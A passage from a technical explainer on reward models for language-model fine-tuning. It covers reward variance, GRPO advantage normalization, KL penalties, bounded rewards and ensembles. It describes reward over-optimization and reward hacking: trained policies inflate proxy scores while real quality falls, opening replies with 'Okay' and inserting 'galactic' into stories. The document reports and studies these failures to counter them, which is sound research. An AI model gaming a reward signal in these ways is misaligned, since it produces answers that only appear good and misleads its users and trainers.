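The last column is the quantity that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* uses to explain such differences. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy would write to a prompt:

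$$\text{Var}(s)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, so reward variance is half the average squared score gap between them. F's wide score gap above the terrible answer adds almost nothing to this variance, because the policy hardly ever writes that answer.

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected value of any reward, including true quality, by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers and details of the network and training objective, but the bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers. Going from E to F divides $V$ by 10,000, which raises the lower bound by a factor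 of about 22, while the actual time rose by a factor of 100.

The first part of the proof bounds the expected update, which is the covariance between the score and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the update has to be small if the scores barely differ. The paper then shows that low reward variance also keeps the higher derivatives of the objective small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training begins.

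A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks everything correctly, and fast with one that misorders almost every pair, provided it scores one very good answer far above all the others. A third shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since reward variance depends on the answers the policy produces. The second and third theorems assume a separate parameter for each answer, as in the example above, and all three assume exact gradients.

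### When a learned reward beat the true one

The paper tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used an existing reward model to define true quality. The researchers trained five new reward models on pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. These models differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy. The rest came from a public collection of other models' answers. A sixth reward kept the order of the true reward's scores but shrank the gaps between them. All the rewards were put on a common scale before the policy was trained.

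| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate learned rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward raised true quality faster than the true reward did, but with longer training, true quality under the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could fall.

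After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so their exact sizes mean little. High variance was not enough in a further experiment with four public reward models. One model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it ranked answers poorly and didn't produce the best policies.

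For someone training a reward model on comparisons, the most useful result may be the effect of where the pairs come from. Taking every pair from the policy doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's own answers, which are the ones that matter in training, but lowered accuracy on other models' answers by 13 points. A developer who chose a reward model by its score on a benchmark of other models' answers would therefore have picked the wrong one.

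### How training treats offset and scale

Subtracting the average score of a prompt's answers from each answer's score removes the offset that comparisons leave undetermined. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead subtracts a baseline predicted by a second network, called the critic. The critic learns by regression, so it has to fit each prompt's offset.

Offsets can still skew the selection of prompts before training starts. Nie and colleagues tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores, but longer conversations got systematically lower scores. Romantic and role-playing prompts ended up over-represented by a factor of four. They now look for prompts with high reward variance across answers.

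Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group with equal numbers of good and mediocre answers, reward models E and F would then give identical advantages of 1 and −1. This fixes the slow learning under F, but only because F's tiny gap reflects a real difference in quality. Scores of 1, 4 and 7 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do scores of 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01. If the last three answers are equally good, the differences between their scores are noise, but they affect the policy as much as real differences would.

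*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and says it causes reward hacking in image generation, where a reward model often gives similar images nearly equal scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of answers. This change made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

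*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a recommender's reward depended on how many people had named an item. If one recommendation matched a single person out of 40 and the others matched nobody, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave it the same advantage as a match with all 40. One run diverged, but another model trained normally and benefited from the division. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a milder alternative. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing.

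When GRPO samples two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards preserves only which answer scored higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. The policy then learns to win comparisons, much as in Nash learning from human feedback, and the size of the gap between the evaluator's scores no longer matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, for a reward with a bonus for variety, dividing changes the mix of answers that training settles on, and that this change doesn't shrink steadily as groups grow.

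Most algorithms also penalize the policy for leaving its starting point $\pi_0$. The usual penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ over the policy's answers. If training without the division reached the exact optimum, the policy would be

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}.$$

A score gap of $g$ therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{g/\lambda}$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Suppose labellers prefer an answer 90% of the time, so the correct Bradley-Terry gap is 2.2. With $\lambda=1$, the policy's odds of writing that answer rise by a factor of 9. If the reward model has memorized its training pairs and gives a gap of 6, the odds rise by a factor of about 400. A penalty that worked for one reward model can be much too weak for another with the same accuracy.

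| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the prompt's average score | The arbitrary offset | Scale, distorted gaps and wrong order |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Differences in scale | Distorted gaps and wrong order, with more noise when answers are close |
| Penalizing distance from the starting policy | Some of the incentive to write extreme answers | Every error in the scores |

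### Over-optimization

None of these steps corrects an evaluator that scores the wrong answer higher. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and a policy trained on a proxy for long enough tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

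True quality rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. With $D$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves for the gain in true quality were close to

$$\text{best-of-N: }\ D(\alpha-\beta D),\qquad\quad \text{policy training: }\ D(\alpha-\beta\log D).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, best-of-N peaks at $D=2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true quality and a smaller decline. A larger policy started out better but over-optimized by about the same amount.

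Random errors can explain only part of this. If the learned score were true quality plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, half of any gain in score would be real, and true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Noisy labels can't be the cause, since the large model's preferences counted as correct by construction, though real judges would add errors.

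Overoptimization also affects methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization when training a policy against a separate evaluator also fits these methods.

Recent models still over-optimize. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on Bradley-Terry rewards for two tasks. In clinical counselling, its score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, although the reward kept rising. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

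The severity of reward hacking varies widely between models and training algorithms. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO with raw scores made two Gemma models and a Llama model worse, while a Qwen model improved throughout training. GRPO was generally more stable, except on the Llama model, whose win rate against its starting version fell from 68% to 52%.

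Results also differ on how much the KL penalty helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Fu and colleagues got better answers by raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. These findings are compatible, because a stronger penalty leaves the policy closer to its starting point after the same number of steps.

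### Does the loss matter?

Regression should arguably be safer than a pairwise loss. The pairwise logistic loss keeps widening the score gap on any pair that labellers always judge the same way, which increases the reward for extreme answers. Regression on ratings from 0 to 4 penalizes a score of 6 even for the best answer in the training data.

A regression loss penalizes inaccurate scores only on the training data. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the evaluator fits a straight line. It will give a 1,000-word answer a score of 10. An evaluator trained on comparisons of the same answers would also prefer the longest one, so both losses would reward the policy for writing longer answers. The error is easier to notice with regression, because a score of 10 is plainly wrong on a scale that ends at 4, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale. With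 either loss, an output layer that can't exceed 4 would remove the extreme score.

Hardly any experiments vary only the loss and then train a policy. The robot and Atari tests of Christiano and colleagues came closest, but they kept retraining the reward model on new clips from the policy, so the results provide little evidence about long training against a fixed evaluator. For language models, the closest test is the joint training in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which resisted over-optimization better but also used extra labels.

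A clean test would start from ratings of one set of answers, derive comparisons from those ratings, and train one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. It would also match the two models' reward variance and compare the resulting policies at equal distances from the initial policy. Otherwise, a difference in reward scale could be mistaken for a difference in robustness. Until someone runs such a test, the case for choosing regression to prevent over-optimization is weak.

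### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues limit the reward after the evaluator has produced its score. The starting policy writes a reference answer to each prompt, and the new policy receives

$$\text{reward}=\sigma(s-s_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over ten references by default. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference. Subtracting $s_{\text{ref}}$ removes the prompt's offset, and the logistic function removes most of the incentive to reach extreme scores. Raising the gap over the reference from 0 to 4 adds 0.48 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02.

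They compared this with other rewards by training a small Gemma model with PPO for one epoch. A language model judged the results. The win rates are measured against the starting policy and adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
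| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Logistic function of the gap over the reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Standardizing failed because it doesn't limit the reward. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling helped in a separate test. Applying the logistic function to the raw score worked much worse than first centring the score with even one reference. This is expected when offsets are arbitrary, because without centring many prompts start on a flat part of the curve.

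These results mostly show the effect of training for too long. Fu and colleagues say their method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint, and it didn't prevent over-optimization in every case. With GRPO on the Llama model, the win rate still fell to 62% with the method, compared with 52% without it. Direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a reward model, reached about 74%.

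One proposed explanation for why bounded rewards help GRPO less is that it has no critic to destabilize. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Once most answers easily beat the reference, their rewards cluster just below 1, which should slow training. Dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges the differences between those rewards and removes the slowdown.

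The reward model's probabilities can also help determine when to stop optimizing. They closely tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, but above that, higher probabilities were a poor indicator of quality.

### Averaging several reward models

Reward models differ in some of their mistakes, so an answer that exploits one model may not score highly with the others. The WARM method averages the weights of several reward models into a single network. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, WARM with five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, far better than a single model's raw scores. But its win rate fell in a second epoch, while the bounded, centred reward held up. Averaging can't remove mistakes that all the models share, and shared mistakes are likely when the models learn from the same comparisons.

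### Fresh comparisons from the policy

As the policy changes, the old comparisons represent its answers less well. Nie and colleagues measured this in their production system. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of that month's pairs correctly, but only 57.2% of the pairs collected by October. Adding the October data raised accuracy on those pairs to 72.1%.

Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that retraining the reward model at $k$ equally spaced points along the policy's path would raise true quality at distance $D$ by $\beta D\log k$, if the coefficients stay the same. They didn't test this prediction. They found that a small reward model gained a lot from four times as many comparisons, but nothing from four passes over the same comparisons instead of one.

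Baldo and colleagues report a less encouraging result. They expanded the original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 drawn from the policy's answers and chosen to correct habits that the reward model had encouraged. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, though the policy's bad habits were mostly different. This was only a partial test of fresh feedback, because they retrained once and picked the preferred answers partly by the old reward model's scores instead of asking people again.

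One remedy is to add penalties to the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may write a penalty for a habit that the reward seems to encourage. A second model checks every new answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The final benchmark scores rose from 3.37 to 3.80 in counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 in creative writing. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared. The right penalty also depends on the reward model's scale, so 0.5 points may be too much or too little for another reward model.

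### Checking progress with a separate evaluator

A rising reward is weak evidence of progress, because over-optimization also raises it. Nie and colleagues therefore compare each new chat model with the previous one using both their pointwise and pairwise preference models, although they use only the pointwise scores in training. They also track win rates separately for conversations from real users and from internal testers, and run a week-long trial with users.

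The reward-model win rate of the team's twelfth version jumped to 70.7% on user conversations but dropped to 43.7% on internal ones. In the trial, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for about 60%, with a limit of 65%. One bad release is weak evidence for an exact limit, but the later versions that stayed within it did better with users.

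Some of a policy's unwanted behaviors don't come from the evaluator. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they now clean the training prompts too.
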